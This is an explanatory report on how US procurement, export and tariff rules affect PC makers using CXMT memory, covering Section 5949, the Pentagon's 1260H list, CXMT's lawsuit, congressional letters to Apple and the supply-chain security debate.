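In August 2026, none of the main US restrictions on CXMT prevented HP, Asus or Acer from selling notebooks with CXMT memory to American consumers. These rules mostly limit what the federal government buys and what companies export to China. Section 5949, the law that affects notebooks most directly, does not take effect until December 23, 2027.

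| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | In force from | Does it stop a private buyer's purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Defence contracts involving listed companies | June 30, 2026, with wider limits a year later | No |
| Section 5949 | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Electronics containing CXMT chips | December 23, 2027 | No |
| Entity List | Exporters of US goods, software and technology | Exports to listed companies | CXMT is not listed | No |
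| Export rules on advanced chip factories | The same exporters | Exports that help develop or make chips there | October 2022 | No |
| Tariff on Chinese-made chips | US importers | A 50% duty on imported chips | January 1, 2025 | No |

### The Section 1260H list

A defence law passed in January 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company, then withdrew the notice the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The updated list in June included CXMT and had 188 companies, up from 134 about 18 months earlier.

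Global Times and Kwon (2026), in *中 CXMT, 美 국방부에 블랙리스트 취소 소송..."중국군과 무관*, call the June decision a relisting, while Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) says the Pentagon kept CXMT on the list after a review. Evertiq's wording is probably closer to the legal position, because a notice withdrawn within hours is unlikely to have taken CXMT off the list. HP was already testing CXMT's memory in February, and the reversal probably made it harder to predict what Washington would do next.

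Listing does not freeze a company's assets, block its imports or bar private companies from trading with it. The main purchasing limits come from a separate provision, Section 805 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which has barred the Pentagon from signing new contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026. From June 30, 2027, it will also bar the Pentagon from buying other suppliers' goods that include a listed company's products, but Congress exempted components.

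A memory chip inside a notebook appears to count as a component. If so, CXMT's listing would not stop even the Pentagon from buying an HP notebook with CXMT memory, because components are exempt. Section 5949 has no exception for components.

The listing can still do commercial damage. Kwon reported that it may restrict access to US research funding and that investors were watching for tougher trade and investment measures. A PC maker might reasonably treat it as a warning of later rules, even though the current ones hardly affect its products.

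### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued the Pentagon in the federal district court in Washington on August 28, 2026, a few weeks after the Nikkei report. It argues that its listing was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process. It also said it "is not affiliated with the Chinese military" and makes its chips for civilian and commercial use, according to The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). CXMT also complained that the listing had been harming its reputation and business since January 2025, Kwon reported.

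The Pentagon has not answered these arguments in public. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon told Reuters it does not comment on litigation. The department's case probably rests on CXMT's links to the Chinese state, and it could point to the company's state-linked shareholders. According to ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer at a Shanghai firm, said the lawsuit would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to label a company as military-linked.

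CXMT's argument about civilian use may not be enough. The law allows the Pentagon to list a company for contributing to China's defence industrial base, which a company can do while selling mainly civilian products. In 2025 the same court upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI on this basis, although it rejected several of the Pentagon's other reasons. It also upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

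Shi was more optimistic about CXMT's chances. He said recent rulings involving Hesai, DJI and the biotech company WuXi AppTec indicated that judges were willing to examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. Alibaba won such relief in July from a restriction on lobbying. But a judge who examines the evidence may still find it sufficient, and temporary relief from one consequence of listing does not take a company off the list.

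No ruling in CXMT's lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Even a complete victory would not lift the coming ban on federal purchases, because Congress named CXMT in Section 5949. The lawsuit matters to PC makers mainly because it could affect CXMT's reputation and the Pentagon's own contracts.

### What Section 5949 will ban

Congress passed Section 5949 in December 2022 as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 and gave agencies and suppliers five years to prepare. It covers chips from CXMT, the flash memory maker YMTC, the contract chipmaker SMIC, and their subsidiaries and affiliates. The Defense and Commerce departments can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government.

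The FAR Council (2026), which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed a rule to implement the law on February 17, 2026. The rule contains two bans:

- Agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include the covered chips. This applies to a notebook with CXMT memory, whether HP bought the chips directly or a company such as Corsair mounted them on a module first.
- For critical systems, agencies also may not buy electronic products that use other products containing the chips. The council's example is a ground control station for a drone. The station may contain no covered chips itself, but the agency cannot buy it if the drone it controls has one.

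Critical systems include those for intelligence, military command and weapons. Payroll, finance and other routine office systems do not count, but agencies could not buy a notebook that contains CXMT memory even for payroll work.

The ban has no minimum purchase size, so it would apply even to an official buying a single notebook with a government payment card.

### Whether the ban covers ordinary notebooks

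Section 5949 does not mention commercial products, so under general purchasing law it applies to them only if the FAR Council decides in writing that exempting them would not be in the government's interest. For off-the-shelf products, which include most notebooks, the head of federal procurement policy must make a similar decision. According to the proposal, both decisions are intended.

An ordinary HP notebook therefore falls under the ban only if these decisions are made. They are likely, since leaving out off-the-shelf electronics would remove much of what the law was meant to cover. The council took public comments until April 20, 2026. It is unclear whether it has since issued a final rule, which could change the details.

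### What suppliers would have to do

Under the proposal, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products before offering them to an agency. If it did not know where the chips came from, it would ask its direct suppliers to check and certify their products. Those suppliers could ask their own suppliers. The company could rely on the answers in good faith, without an outside audit, unless it had reason to doubt them.

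This would be easier for HP than for Acer if the buying arrangements reported in February still hold. HP would know whose chips it had ordered, while Acer would need a certificate from its contract manufacturer, which might need one from a module maker.

The company would then certify in its offer that the products contained no covered chips. If some did, it would have to disclose the product, the chip's maker and whether alternatives existed. If it found or suspected covered chips after winning the contract, it would have 72 hours to report them. The law allows up to 60 days, but the council argued that the security risk justified a shorter deadline.

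A supplier that reports a problem with another company's product would not face civil liability for the disclosure. If the supplier made the product itself, it would be protected only if it could document a thorough effort to find and remove the chips. A company that knowingly certifies something false could face damages under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

The FAR Council estimated that the rule would cost the public $489 million in its first year and about $1.8 billion over ten years. It expected most companies to review everything they might sell to the government rather than recheck their products for each contract. For a notebook maker, the simplest way to pass such a review might be to keep CXMT's chips out of all its American models, including those sold only to consumers, which the rule doesn't cover.

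### Exceptions and waivers

Agencies would not have to remove CXMT chips from equipment they already owned on December 23, 2027. They could keep using and repairing it, including with spare parts that contain the chips.

Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt for another year, until December 23, 2028. Notebook makers would find this exception hard to use, because an agency can usually buy a similar machine with memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

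The head of an agency could also waive the ban for up to two years at a time, and renew the waiver. This would require two findings:

- After consulting the Commerce Department, the agency head finds that no compliant product is available when needed, at US market prices or at a price that isn't prohibitive.
- After consulting the defence secretary or the director of national intelligence, the agency head finds that the waiver is not likely to compromise critical national security interests.

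Several senior officials, including the defence secretary, could also grant waivers on national security grounds. A severe memory shortage could make the first finding easier, but an agency willing to pay the market price would probably still find compliant notebooks.

### CXMT and the Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports to listed companies but does not forbid anyone from buying their products. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), American companies need a licence to deal with listed firms, and the government is likely to refuse it. In practice, the requirement covers goods, software and technology subject to US export rules.

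CXMT was not on the list in August 2026, though it had come close. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that a committee of several government departments had approved adding CXMT in 2025. The Trump administration held off on adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) also reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Supply chain sources gave DIGITIMES a broadly similar account in July of a plan that Washington had not announced.

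As of November 12, Commerce had not added any companies to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. Later that month, it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that it suspected of diverting AI chips to China. CXMT is not among the companies named in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

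The risk to CXMT's customers has risen slightly, since Commerce is adding companies again and the committee has reportedly already given its approval. But all seven companies added were outside China, so their addition is weak evidence that the US government has become more willing to confront the Chinese government.

Listing CXMT would make it harder for the company to get American machines, parts and software for its factories, though it would not make HP's notebooks illegal in any country. The restrictions could reduce CXMT's output or delay new products, leaving a notebook maker that had just spent two quarters testing its memory with a less reliable supplier.

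### Sharing product information with CXMT

An American company may need an export licence to give CXMT some technical information, even though CXMT is not on the Entity List. This requirement probably comes from Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. The section requires a licence for anything subject to US export rules, including technology, if the sender knows it will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

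The original rule counted DRAM chips made at 18 nanometres or less as advanced, and CXMT's newest process is about 16 nanometres. The Commerce Department now sets the limit by memory cell size and bits per square millimetre, and CXMT's newest chips probably still count as advanced.

This could complicate qualification. HP can read CXMT's data sheets without a licence, because receiving information is not an export. It can also refer to published standards such as JEDEC's. But if a CXMT chip fails in a hot notebook and HP's engineers trace the fault to part of the circuit, they may need a licence to send CXMT an analysis that helps it redesign the chip. The rule can also apply to Acer and Asus, which are Taiwanese, if the information includes controlled American technology.

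HP could avoid much of this problem by reporting only that a part had failed and asking for a better one, but faults would then probably take longer to fix.

### The tariff on Chinese chips

The United States doubled its duty on Chinese-made semiconductors to 50% at the start of 2025. An American company that imported $100 of loose CXMT chips for repairs would owe $50.

Finished notebooks face a different duty because customs officers classify them as computers, and the rate depends mainly on the country where they were made. If HP imports two notebooks from the same factory that are identical except that one has Samsung memory and the other has CXMT memory, it should pay the same rate on both. The chip tariff therefore gives PC makers little reason to keep CXMT's memory out of notebooks for the American market.

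### Three notebooks with CXMT memory

The following examples assume that HP has built three identical notebooks, each with CXMT memory.

If HP sells a notebook with CXMT memory to a private customer in Germany, none of the US rules in the table prevents the sale. HP may have needed an export licence for some of its technical discussions with CXMT, but that would depend on what it told CXMT, not on where it sold the notebook. Section 5949 would prevent the sale if the buyer were a US Army base in Germany in 2028, because it applies to federal agencies wherever they buy.

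Another goes to a student in Ohio. This sale was legal in August 2026 and will remain legal after December 2027 unless the rules change. HP would not have to tell the student about the CXMT chips. The proposed rule would require some chip designers to tell private customers about covered chips, but only if the designers buy from SMIC or from companies the government adds later.

The US government could still ban such sales. Shepardson reported that on November 12 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the commerce secretary to bar CXMT from the US market. His request implies that no ban already existed. The Commerce Department might be able to impose one under its powers over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban American sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

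The last notebook is part of an order for 1,000 machines that the Department of Agriculture places with a reseller in March 2028. If the final rule follows the proposal, the sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The reseller asks HP whether the notebooks contain covered chips. HP checks its parts lists and finds CXMT memory.
2. The reseller either offers a version with other memory or discloses the CXMT chips in its offer.
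3. If it discloses them, the department decides whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver, or whether to buy from another company.
4. The exception for products with no alternative source is still available in March 2028, but it probably does not apply, because HP can supply the same notebook with Samsung memory. A waiver is unlikely for the same reason.

The department would therefore probably reject the notebooks with CXMT memory. If it had bought the same machines on December 22, 2027, it could have kept them and replaced faulty modules with more CXMT memory.

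The certification covers the products a company supplies to the government, so HP could use CXMT's chips in Germany and still sell other notebooks to the department and its other federal customers.

### How much the law explains

No ban required the three brands to keep the August notebooks from American consumers. The export rules don't explain the decision either, because they apply to HP's dealings with CXMT in the same way whether the notebooks go to Ohio or Germany. The Section 1260H list has little effect on private sales, although Nikkei's sources said PC makers had to take it into account.

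Section 5949 is a better explanation because it makes the American market different from the German one. PC makers often sell the same business notebooks to companies and government agencies. A model launched in August 2026 and sold for 18 months would still be available in February 2028, two months after the ban begins. HP would have to change the memory before the ban or make sure no agency bought the affected machines.

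But this applies less to budget consumer notebooks, if DIGITIMES was right that those were the models involved. Agencies buy fewer of them, and a model replaced after a year would be gone before the ban. HP had also reportedly decided by early February, before the FAR Council published its proposal, to use CXMT's chips only outside the United States. The law was already more than three years old, though, so HP could have been preparing for the ban without knowing the details.

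HP probably kept the notebooks out of the US partly because it was cautious about what Washington might do. An Entity List decision was reportedly waiting for political approval, and members of Congress were attacking the use of Chinese memory. If Commerce had banned CXMT's chips after HP shipped them to American shops, HP might have had to withdraw the notebooks or replace their memory. Even without a ban, Congress and government customers could have questioned HP about the chips.

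At the volumes Nikkei described, the three brands could avoid that risk with little effect on their sales. Even 300,000 notebooks, a generous estimate, would be about 0.5% of the PCs shipped worldwide in the third quarter, and the brands could easily sell that many outside the United States. A small legal or political risk would have been enough to make them leave out the country, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how seriously they took it. Their choice would be more informative if they had enough CXMT memory for several million notebooks, because they could then lose sales by avoiding American buyers.

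## The dispute over American companies buying Chinese memory

Public debate in Washington about CXMT's chips focused mostly on Apple. HP, Asus and Acer reportedly started using the chips without announcing it, but Apple first asked the US government for reassurance, and the request leaked. Within two months, lawmakers from both parties had objected and the commerce secretary had publicly opposed the purchase.

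### Apple's request and tests

In late June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Apple was lobbying the Trump administration about buying CXMT's memory. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, Apple had first approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier and wanted a guarantee that the department would not put CXMT on the Entity List. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices and blamed "unsustainable" memory prices, as Qi (2026) noted in *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

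Apple did not need permission to buy CXMT's memory chips, but a listing could have made CXMT a less reliable supplier just as Apple finished testing the chips.

On July 8 the *Financial Times* reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China while lobbying for wider use (Constantin, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*, 2026). Apple told lawmakers that using the chips in China would leave more memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for products sold in countries such as the United States (MacRumors, *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips*, 2026).

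By August, Apple and CXMT had held early talks about supply, according to China Economic Review's *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report. Apple would need a licence to share some technical information but not to buy standard chips, so the summary is too broad when it says Apple would need Washington's approval before it could work with CXMT.

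### The letters from Congress

Some members of Congress wanted action against CXMT long before the shortage. In 2023 the Republican chairs of two House committees asked the Commerce Department whether it had enough evidence to impose export controls on the company, according to The Hill's *House panel leaders want Raimondo to fight China’s Micron chip ban*. In a letter, Republican Senator Risch and Democratic Senator Schumer (2025) called for adding CXMT to the Entity List and applying the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

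On July 14, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they asked the administration to:

- speed up a review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List
- bar American companies from buying memory from CXMT or the flash memory maker YMTC for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure
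- work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both companies out of allied supply chains

The purchasing ban they proposed would not cover an iPhone or a notebook sold to an ordinary customer.

Seven senators, four Republicans and three Democrats, went further in a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on July 29. Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026) reports that they urged Apple not to use the chips even in products meant only for China. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, they also asked Apple seven questions, with a deadline of August 21, including what product information it had shared with CXMT, whether CXMT had licences for the patents its chips might use, and whether Apple had asked American or allied memory makers for more supply.

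They had reason to think a letter might work. In 2022 Apple considered using YMTC's flash memory in iPhones, and four senators asked the director of national intelligence to review YMTC, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers warn Apple against using Chinese chips in next iPhone*. Apple backed away after the scrutiny. But memory was not scarce in late 2022, so Apple gave up much less than it would have in the summer of 2026.

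Several of the senators also had local interests to protect. Mike Crapo and James Risch represent Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters. Micron is building a plant in Schumer's state, New York, and SK Hynix is building one in Jim Banks's state, Indiana. This helps explain why they took up the issue, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Lutnick's statement and what followed

Lutnick told the *Wall Street Journal* on August 14 that the Trump administration was "not in favor of" Apple's plan and that there had to be other solutions to the memory shortage. Asked whether he had told Apple this directly, he answered, "Plainly," according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

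Apple came closest to a public reply in the same article, where its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests but said that "we have to look at all options," including pressing existing suppliers to produce more in the United States. He also said that memory did not need much customisation. Stanciuc pointed out that this made Apple less likely to need a licence, because it could buy a standard part without giving CXMT its designs, and concluded that Lutnick could not stop the purchase.

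That was true of the rules in force, but the Commerce Department could still have put CXMT on the Entity List or tried to ban its chips from the American market. Apple also needs the administration's goodwill on tariffs, so a clear warning from Lutnick might have influenced the company without any new rule.

Ten days later, Micron's shares fell on a report that the administration would let Apple buy Chinese memory. The report seems to contradict Lutnick, though officials can oppose a purchase without blocking it. In September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as considering a purchase.

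Apple had not answered the senators by July 30, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Warn Apple on Chinese Memory Chips* (2026), and no reply appears to have become public since. As of early December, there also appears to be no confirmation that Apple has sold a device with CXMT memory.

The pressure on Lutnick grew in the autumn. In his November letter asking Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market, Senator Tom Cotton also called for denying the company American technology. Cotton said CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority," Shepardson reported. Other lawmakers were criticising Lutnick over exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China, a separate issue that made it harder for him to look lenient on CXMT. A White House official said President Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

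The MATCH Act, which Micron supported, is the best-known bill affecting CXMT. It would limit the machines CXMT can buy, but it would not stop Apple or HP from buying CXMT's finished chips.

The administration had reportedly held off on listing CXMT to avoid friction with China. Its long pause in Entity List additions began around the time Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a one-year trade truce in October 2025. Commerce could therefore leave CXMT off the list even if officials found the senators' case convincing.

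### Money for a company linked to China's military

Moolenaar and Whitesides argued that every purchase of Chinese memory by an American company would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of the technology. The senators said that Apple is such a demanding buyer that its approval would encourage other companies to buy from CXMT, no matter where Apple sold the finished devices.

CXMT replies, as it does in its lawsuit, that it makes standard chips for civilian use. But standard chips can also go into military equipment, and a company can use profits from phone chips to improve chips for any customer. CXMT's argument is therefore a better response to the claim that it makes weapons parts than to the worry about its growth.

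How much a purchase would add to CXMT's revenue depends on whether memory is scarce. If Apple bought 8GB of CXMT memory for each of 10 million iPhones in one quarter, it would pay about $1.2 billion at the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $15 per gigabyte. That is 7% of CXMT's revenue for that quarter.

But CXMT was already selling everything it made. If Apple had not bought those chips, a company such as Xiaomi probably would have. CXMT would gain only the difference in price, about $60 million if Apple paid 5% more. In a glut, the same order could bring in $1.2 billion that CXMT would not otherwise earn.

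The claim that every purchase is a direct subsidy is therefore weak for 2026. The senators' argument about encouraging other buyers is stronger, because Apple's approval could still help CXMT win customers when memory is plentiful. That argument applies less to HP, Asus and Acer, which bought small quantities and would not confirm the purchases.

### Lower prices and a fourth supplier

The economic case for buying Chinese memory is that a fourth large supplier should eventually lower prices and give device makers an alternative when another supplier has a problem.

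Consumers would benefit less in the short term than this suggests. The senators noted that CXMT sometimes charged more than its competitors and had recently raised prices for existing customers, so buying from it would help Apple or HP mainly by letting them make more devices.

Apple's plan to free up other suppliers' chips for American products would help Apple more than consumers as a whole. Like the notebook brands' purchases, it would mostly redirect chips from CXMT's other customers without adding to the total supply.

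CXMT might not have had enough chips for Apple. Zafar (2026) writes in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* that Chinese phone makers would get priority because of China's own shortage, even if Washington approved the purchase.

Opponents of buying from CXMT think its competition would reduce choice in the long run. The senators said subsidised Chinese companies in steel, batteries and shipbuilding had pushed prices below market levels and forced Western producers out of business. They noted that CXMT had run heavy losses, which state investors covered, and had become profitable only because of the shortage.

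New DRAM makers usually lose money while they build factories and improve their yields, so losses alone don't prove that a company is trying to drive out its rivals. The United States also subsidises memory production, and in 2024 awarded Micron more than $6 billion towards new plants. But if CXMT's state investors were willing to cover losses for longer than Micron's shareholders, CXMT could keep expanding through a price collapse that forced Micron to stop expanding. The three established companies would probably survive such a collapse, but one of them could stop making ordinary notebook memory, which would leave buyers with fewer suppliers again.

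### American factories and dependence on China

Senator Chuck Schumer's office warned in *Schumer Demands Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* that Apple's purchases would harm American workers and central New York's growing memory industry. Memory companies are also expanding in Idaho, Indiana and Virginia.

Purchases in 2026 were unlikely to hurt those projects directly, because Micron could sell all its output and was signing five-year contracts that commit customers to buy. But Micron is paying now for plants that will reach full production around the end of the decade, when memory prices could be lower. It lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, when the market was weak, and another competitor could make the next downturn worse. Investors who expect that may want Micron to build less.

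For a device maker, the more immediate risk is that Beijing might cut off its memory supply, as it did with other chips in October 2025. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of chips from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers including Honda had to cut production. Beijing could do the same with memory in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

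The risk depends on how much a company buys and how quickly it can replace the supply:

- If HP buys 2% of its memory from CXMT and keeps other suppliers approved for the same models, losing those chips would cost it a few sales.
- If HP buys 30% from CXMT and the three large memory makers have no spare output, it might have to cut notebook production by nearly a third.

Buying a small amount of CXMT memory makes HP less dependent on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron without making it very dependent on China. The senators doubted that purchases would stay small, but testing CXMT's memory doesn't commit a company to a larger order. A limit on CXMT's share of a company's purchases could therefore deal with the risk as well as a complete ban would.

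### What a tampered memory chip could do

The senators asked Apple what data CXMT's memory or staff could collect. Neither they nor the two House members gave an example of a tampered CXMT chip.

A DRAM chip is a plausible target because it holds whatever the processor is working on, including passwords, encryption keys and parts of the operating system. But it has no internet connection, and it responds only when the processor reads or writes data. To steal a file, a tampered chip would need help from software on the notebook. An attack might work like this:

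1. Someone at the chipmaker adds a small hidden circuit that looks for an unusual pattern of data.
2. The attacker puts that pattern into the notebook's memory, for example through a web page or a downloaded program.
3. The circuit changes a bit in a part of memory that controls what each program may do.
4. The attacker's program gains full control and sends files out over the notebook's own internet connection.

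Researchers have shown that changing bits in memory can be enough to take over a computer. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues repeatedly read one row of memory cells until electrical interference changed bits in neighbouring rows. The fault, known as Rowhammer, affected 110 of the 129 modules they tested, which came from three major manufacturers. In *Phoenix* (2025), a team at ETH Zurich and Google found that the problem persists in DDR5. The team produced errors in all 15 SK Hynix modules it tested and took control of a PC in as little as 109 seconds.

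These were accidental weaknesses in chips from trusted companies, so they are not evidence against CXMT. But they suggest that a hostile chipmaker would not need a hidden circuit, because it could weaken the protection against Rowhammer and call that a design fault if someone noticed.

Hiding a reliable attack inside a DRAM chip would still be difficult. On a common type of DDR5 module, the processor spreads each 64-byte block across four chips, so each chip stores only every fourth byte. Many processors also scramble data before storing it, and a memory chip can't easily identify which program the data belongs to. Splitting gives less protection with soldered LPDDR5X, because one chip may hold a whole block.

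Some business notebooks can encrypt everything in memory, which would stop a tampered chip from reading the data it stores but not from corrupting it. Corrupting data or failing on command is easier than spying, and could be serious in a weapon or a power station.

Qualification tests would probably miss a well-hidden circuit, because it would do nothing until it received the right pattern. A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the expected design, but this destroys the chip, so only a sample can be checked.

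Tampering is therefore possible in principle, but it is a weak reason to keep CXMT out of budget notebooks. An attacker can usually get into an ordinary user's computer with malicious software or a stolen password, and one proven case of tampering would probably end CXMT's export business. The argument for excluding CXMT is much stronger for military and intelligence systems, where a single successful attack could be worth years of preparation.

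### Whether a refusal would make a difference

If one company refused to buy from CXMT during a shortage, CXMT would lose little revenue because it could sell the chips to another customer. Opponents of the purchases can reply that a joint refusal would have more effect, which is presumably why Moolenaar and Whitesides wanted to involve South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Even a joint refusal would have had little effect at first, because CXMT sold so little abroad. Later, CXMT would probably struggle to reach its reported goal of 30% of the world market without foreign customers.

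Taiwan is not on the lawmakers' list of partners, although Acer and Asus are based there. If HP boycotted Chinese memory and those two companies did not, HP would be at a disadvantage in countries where all three brands compete.

### The Chinese response

Chinese commentators presented Apple's request as proof that American restrictions were hurting American companies. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst interviewed by Global Times, called the Pentagon's list "self-imposed shackles." Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said that buying locally would cut Apple's transport costs. He thought Apple wanted official clearance because Washington might tighten its rules later.

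Zhou's explanation is convincing and fits the notebook brands' caution. Ma's claim is exaggerated, because the Pentagon's list doesn't stop Apple from buying Chinese memory and the restrictions didn't cause the shortage.

On June 25 He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, urged the United States to stop adding Chinese companies to the list and said China had to take countermeasures. He was speaking about the list as a whole, not Apple's purchases. CXMT did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Cotton's letter.

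China has also restricted foreign memory on security grounds. In May 2023 its internet regulator, without publishing technical evidence, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. This restriction makes it harder for Beijing to object in principle when Washington keeps Chinese memory out of government computers. But it did not cover ordinary consumers, so it is a poor precedent for the wider ban Cotton wants.

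### How HP, Acer and Asus are exposed

HP is more exposed to pressure from Washington than Acer and Asus are. Congress can call HP's executives to a hearing, and the US government can regulate what the company buys anywhere in the world. The two Taiwanese companies have to follow American rules mainly when they sell in the United States or use controlled American technology.

The table shows how the main proposals would affect notebooks with CXMT memory.

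| Proposal | HP notebook sold to a German consumer | Acer or Asus notebook sold to a German consumer | Notebook sold to an American consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge senators wanted from Apple, if HP made it too | Ruled out | Not affected | Ruled out for HP only |
| The House members' limits on purchases for AI, federal and critical systems | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Adding CXMT to the Entity List | Legal, but supply might suffer | Legal, but supply might suffer | Legal, but supply might suffer |
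| Cotton's proposal to bar CXMT from the US market | Probably not affected | Probably not affected | Probably banned for every brand |

Only a worldwide pledge like the one the senators wanted from Apple would directly stop HP from selling the kind of notebook Nikkei described. HP would then lose those sales, while Acer and Asus could keep selling such notebooks.

Asus and Acer are also subject to Taiwan's export controls. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of companies to which exports need a licence. Like the US Entity List, this list restricts exports to the companies on it, not purchases from them, so Asus and Acer could still buy CXMT's chips even if Taiwan added CXMT.

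In their July letter, the House members named HP and Dell as companies that had reportedly begun testing Chinese memory, but did not ask either company to stop. No American official appears to have publicly addressed Acer or Asus about CXMT, or to have responded directly to the August report that HP was already selling notebooks with CXMT chips.
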